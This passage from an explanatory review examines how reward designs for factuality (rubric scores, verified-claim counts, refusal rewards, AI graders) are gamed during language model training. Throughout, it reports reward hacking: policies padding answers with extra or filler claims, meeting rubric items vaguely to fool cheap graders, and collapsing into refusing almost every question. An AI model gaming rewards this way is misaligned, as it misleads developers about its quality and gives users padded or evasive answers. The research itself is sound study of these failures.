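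The edit also hardly changed answer length, whereas a simple length penalty shortened answers substantially. For Llama trained with GRM, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Which win rate is the better guide depends on whether the lost text was useful. For Gemma trained with GRM, the penalty also increased exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer, a small sign that the model was substituting them for length.

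*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Its method edits only a reward model's final layer. It has corrections for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and applies those that most affect the scores on a new dataset. The researchers trained two policies with the original and edited rewards and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade new answers. The edited reward reduced the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 331 words to 285, raised their quality from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, and halved the measure of sycophancy. For a small Llama model, length and sycophancy also fell, while quality stayed the same. The evaluation didn't check facts separately or count claims, so a policy that kept all its false claims and cut only the words around them could have produced much the same results.

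## Rewards built from checklists and verified claims

A length correction adjusts the reward regardless of an answer's content. Some developers instead divide the judgement into smaller questions. For example, they may grade an answer against a rubric, or look up each claim and reward the supported ones. These rewards have explicit formulas, so one can calculate how much an extra claim adds.

### Points for covering a checklist

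A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. A language model grades each criterion, and gₖ is 1 if it marks criterion k as met and 0 if not. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. A criterion for something undesirable has a negative weight, and the answer earns the size of that weight by avoiding the fault.

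Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for listing its side effects and 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer that does only the first two gets 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8, even if it also makes six false claims that no criterion covers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers.

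GPT-4o-mini was easy to exploit. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In another fifth, the answer mentioned the right topic but didn't make the required claim. These errors probably favour broad answers, since an answer that mentions many topics will loosely match more criteria.

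A better grader can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average 1-to-7 ratings without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
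| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They point out that listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

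### More claims at a similar error rate

The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and they made more claims, including more incorrect ones. In an appendix, Mahmoud and colleagues follow 200 prompts through eight stages of training and correlate the criteria met with the claims made. They compare each prompt only with itself across stages, because hard questions get both low rubric scores and more errors.

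| Criteria met | Correlation with total claims | With incorrect claims | With the share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to contain | 0.439 | 0.204 | −0.008 |
| Things to avoid | 0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |

As answers met more "contain" criteria, they made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect showed no similar trend. Claim volume seems to have increased while precision stayed roughly constant.

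The fall in rated factual correctness doesn't contradict this, because the ratings were based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. Under the panel's instructions, only answers with no detectable error scored 7, while those with one or two errors scored 5, three or four scored 3, and five or more scored 1. A four-claim answer with one error would get about 5 and a twelve-claim answer with three errors about 3, although 75% of the claims are correct in both. The panel was also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but the instructions partly determined the panel's preference for the original model.

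Mahmoud and colleagues say that the link to the type of criterion is only correlational. Length, number of claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if something else had made the answers longer. The researchers also trained each model only once.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to a causal test. They trained the same model on the same medical rubrics, but had a language model raise the weights of the "avoid" criteria. With the ordinary weights, answers averaged 9,195 characters and won 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers. With the raised weights, they averaged 9,106 characters and won 8.5%. The imbalance in weights may therefore not be the main cause. But Ryu and colleagues don't report how much the weights rose, and raising them would achieve little if the grader seldom noticed the faults.

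### How claim checkers count support

Rewards based on verified claims need software that finds the claims and checks them. FActScore, from 2023, splits biographies into short facts and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, handles other subjects. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, discards claims irrelevant to the question, and searches the web for evidence about the rest. VeriScore, also from 2024, reads the surrounding sentences for context, extracts only verifiable claims, and compares each with web search results.

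VeriScore's developers left out the relevance check because they found that SAFE's also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore therefore credits filler claims too.

The checkers are fairly accurate, and they err mostly by rejecting claims they should accept. In the reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two researchers had agreed with each other on 78% before discussing them. On the claims where the two had agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore tends to underestimate claim precision.

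Measured precision depends heavily on the evidence the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the claim precision of full-length biographies fell by about twenty percentage points and the ranking of the training methods changed.

An early use of these counts was to choose training examples. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that ordinary preference training favoured longer, more detailed answers and led models to make more false claims. They first tried to fix this by training Llama 2 7B to write biographies using preference pairs in which the winning answer came from a model with access to retrieved documents. These answers were more accurate, but training on them raised the number of errors per biography from 23.7 to 34.9 and lowered the number of correct facts from 13.5 to 12.7. When both answers in each pair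 came from the model itself and the researchers used FActScore to pick the winner, errors fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7, and correct facts rose from 13.4 to 15.4. They conclude that training a model to state facts it doesn't know encourages it to invent others.

Their full method ranked answers to factual questions by claim precision and kept an ordinary reward for following instructions. With Llama 2 70B, it scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than standard training, and an AI judge preferred its general answers 51.2% of the time. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method, the gain on biographies was 2.6 points and the win rate was 37.7%. However, they had to use different reward models because the originals were unreleased.

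### What one more claim is worth

Claim precision alone is a poor reward, because an answer with one certain fact scores as well as an answer with fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three terms:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference answer)

As before, S counts supported claims and T counts all claims. The logarithm rewards detail, and the judge is meant to keep answers relevant. Chen and colleagues score each new answer during training. This would have been impractical with the original VeriScore, which took two minutes per answer, but their faster version takes less than five seconds. They report 23.1 percentage points higher claim precision and 23% more supported claims, averaged over six benchmarks.

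According to Amatya and colleagues, the released settings set λ to 0, which removes the explicit reward for detail. But the first term still rewards volume. Since S is claim precision P times T, the first term equals PT / (1 + T), which rises with T when P is constant.

| Claims | Claim precision | Supported | Unsupported | S / (1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 | 0.76 |
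| 40 | 80% | 32 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 | 0.73 |

An answer with 10 unsupported claims out of 40 therefore earns a higher reward than an answer with 1 out of 5. But the benefit of adding claims shrinks quickly. At 80% precision, going from 5 claims to 20 adds about 0.1 to the reward, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.02.

Now suppose a policy could add one more claim, which has probability q of being supported. The expected value of the first term becomes (S + q) / (T + 2). This is an improvement if

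(S + q)(T + 1) > S(T + 2)

which simplifies to

q > S / (1 + T)

An extra claim therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S / (1 + T). That value is always below the answer's claim precision, so adding a claim that is somewhat less reliable than the answer's average can still raise the expected reward. With four of five claims supported, adding a claim that is 70% likely to be supported raises the expected reward from 0.667 to 0.671, although it lowers expected precision. With 16 of 20 supported, adding the same claim lowers the expected reward from 0.762 to 0.759.

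A policy that states its surest claims first should eventually stop gaining reward by adding more. If its first claim is 95% likely to be supported, the next 90%, and so on in steps of five percentage points, the best answer under precision alone has one claim. Under S / (1 + T), the best answer has five, with an expected reward of 0.71. Adding the logarithmic term with λ = 0.1 raises the best number to seven. Whether seven claims are better than five depends on the reader.

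The calculation does not measure whether a claim answers the question. If a policy can state few correct facts about a person but many about that person's profession, facts about the profession are the safest claims to add. Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

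### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five methods for making models more factual and compared the results on the same questions. They included FLAME and Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. A third method, FactAlign, treats an answer as good if its F1 score, with a target of 100 supported claims, exceeds the model's own average. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers and also give credit for some refusals.

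The table shows the results for biographies. The last column is F1@20, which has a target of 20 supported claims and here counts only relevant ones.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Claim precision | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
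| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model, on these biographies or on three other question sets. FAITH's claim precision rose significantly after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but only because its average biography had shrunk to three words. The only other significant gain was a small one of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1.

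These results don't refute the original papers. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The reward barely changed during this short run. The rise in biography precision that Chen and colleagues reported, from 25.9% to 47.1%, might require the full training. Amatya and colleagues also used only one small model and trained it once with each method.

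The best evidence in favour of checking claims comes from FactAlign's released model, which Amatya and colleagues compared with its starting model on 190 prompts. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, while the total number of claims barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.2.

Their own attempt to retrain FactAlign on a smaller model, without its general-purpose training data, had a different result. Average length fell from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. Under a length penalty, these answers would have scored better because they were shorter.

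Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Its reward tended to be higher for biographies with more filler, so a policy could gain by adding it, but there is little sign that FactGRPO learned to do so. Its biographies averaged 1.1 filler claims (all supported claims minus the relevant ones), compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On more varied questions, FactGRPO averaged 4.4 and the untrained model 4.0. The AI judge of relevance also overcounted filler, since the human labellers confirmed only 55% of the claims it rejected as irrelevant.

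### When saying less earns more

Harsher rewards make silence attractive. This is easiest to calculate for short questions, where the policy either answers or refuses. Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and a refusal a. If the policy's answer has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Reward scheme | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays when p exceeds |
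|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The 10% threshold belongs to the short-answer reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A policy that follows this threshold would guess even when its answer is probably wrong.

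KnowRL's reward favors refusing any question the policy has less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the policy came to refuse 97–100% of questions. These runs used a higher learning rate than the KnowRL paper specified or skipped its first training stage. When the researchers followed the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%, so the incentive to refuse doesn't always lead the policy to refuse nearly everything.

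Scores that ignore refusals can hide such a collapse. KnowRL's released model declined to answer 93.0% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 10.2% for its starting model. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excluded refusals.

Refusals can also be useful. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. On four sets of questions without supporting documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When the researchers instead treated refusals as wrong, correct answers rose to 36.7%, but wrong answers rose to 63.3%. With the first set of rewards, the model evidently refused many questions it would have got wrong while still answering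 most of those it would have got right.

For long answers, the closest equivalent is a reward given only if nothing in the answer is wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) contrasts a binary reward of this kind, which penalises any factual inconsistency, with the gradual reward of Chen and colleagues. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with four claims has an 81% chance of getting the reward, and an answer with twelve has a 54% chance. Each additional claim lowers the expected reward unless it is certain, so the policy maximises its expected reward by making a single safe claim or none.

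*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an all-or-nothing reward on two small models. An answer earned 1 if the context document or reliable general knowledge supported every factual sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. In early runs, one model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. Even then, the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6 for that model and from 16.0 to 11.7 for the other.

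Precision rewards can also shorten answers through the choice of training pairs, because removing false statements makes an answer shorter as well as more accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained a comparison model with DPO, they used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Otherwise the model could have learned to favor shorter answers.

### Rewarding coverage and precision together

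Wang and colleagues combined the all-or-nothing support score with a checklist of key points for each question. The combined reward gave a weight of 0.5 to support, 0.4 to checklist coverage, and 0.1 to whether an AI judge preferred the answer to the original model's. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an answer with one unsupported sentence still earns credit for its coverage. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of questions.

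| Reward | Answers with every factual sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding only the checklist more than doubled the number of factual sentences and cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half, but individual sentences may not have become less reliable. If errors were independent across sentences, the results would imply that about 91% of the untrained model's sentences were supported, compared with about 94% of the checklist-trained model's. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster, but Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed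 much less than the other measures. As in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the checklist seems to have increased the number of claims rather than the error rate.

The combined reward improved both support and coverage. With the second model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, while the number of factual sentences fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8. Answers can therefore cover more of what a question needs without making more claims.

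Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK that also penalises filler. A grader divides an answer into sentences and judges whether each is correct and necessary. To measure necessity, the grader splits one credit for each rubric criterion equally among the sentences that address that criterion. A sentence that alone addresses two criteria gets two credits, and two sentences that make the same point get half a credit each. The grader then sets a threshold and counts sentences below it as unnecessary.

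Precision in FORK is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, while recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward is their harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filler sentence lowers precision without raising recall, so it reduces the reward even when it is true. Packing several claims into one sentence gains little when at least one of them is likely to be wrong, because a single error makes the whole sentence count as incorrect.

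Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, which was not given the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Correct and necessary sentences | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
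| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| AI judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the ordinary rubric reward and covered slightly less of the rubric. Ryu and colleagues' headline improvement, from 10.6% to 68.0%, is over OnlineRubrics, the strongest of the earlier coverage rewards. A version of FORK that gives recall more weight matched the ordinary reward's coverage (35.8%) with answers about half as long.

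The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the rubric barely helped, probably because they were only two items among many. FORK applies the same standards to each sentence, so it penalizes every unnecessary or false one.

A much simpler reward also reached a high win rate, 65.4%, without checking each sentence. It used an AI judge's overall preference between the policy's answer and the original model's, based on coverage, necessity and correctness together. FORK's advantage over this reward is clearer in coverage, where FORK scored 32.5% against 27.5%.

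Ryu and colleagues also separately tested FORK's judgements of necessity. They deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK had marked as unnecessary. Rubric coverage hardly fell until they had removed about 40% of the sentences. When they instead asked a language model directly which sentences were unnecessary, coverage fell gradually from the start. However, this test measures only coverage of the rubric's criteria, so a useful caution that no criterion mentions would count as unnecessary.

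### How much depends on AI graders

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these studies, graded the answers during training and judged the results. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of language models with medical and science experts on roughly 6,400 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails. They matched the experts about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. This shows that the panel can apply a rubric, but not that its preferences between whole answers match people's.

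Cheaper graders may award points for things an answer doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied it, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A policy trained with such a grader can therefore exploit the rubric by making general remarks instead of stating the required facts, as well as by adding extra claims.

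Graders also disagree about whether claims are supported. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on support, detail and preference, then had it write biographies without a source document. Gemini 3 Flash rated 15.6% of the biographies as fully supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 41.4% of the same biographies that way.

The instructions given to a grader can affect win rates even more than the choice of grader. Ryu and colleagues measured win rates against the original model using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which tell the judge to count errors and mark down padding. When they repeated some comparisons with different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. A variant with answers almost twice as long, averaging 6,748 characters, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, slightly above FORK. Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for the ordinary rubric reward, so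 its win rate of 3.1% may also depend heavily on the instructions.

None of these studies asked people which final answers they preferred. Ordinary raters might like the long answers from checklist-trained models that the AI panels rejected, just as Wu and Aji's crowd workers favoured long answers despite major errors.
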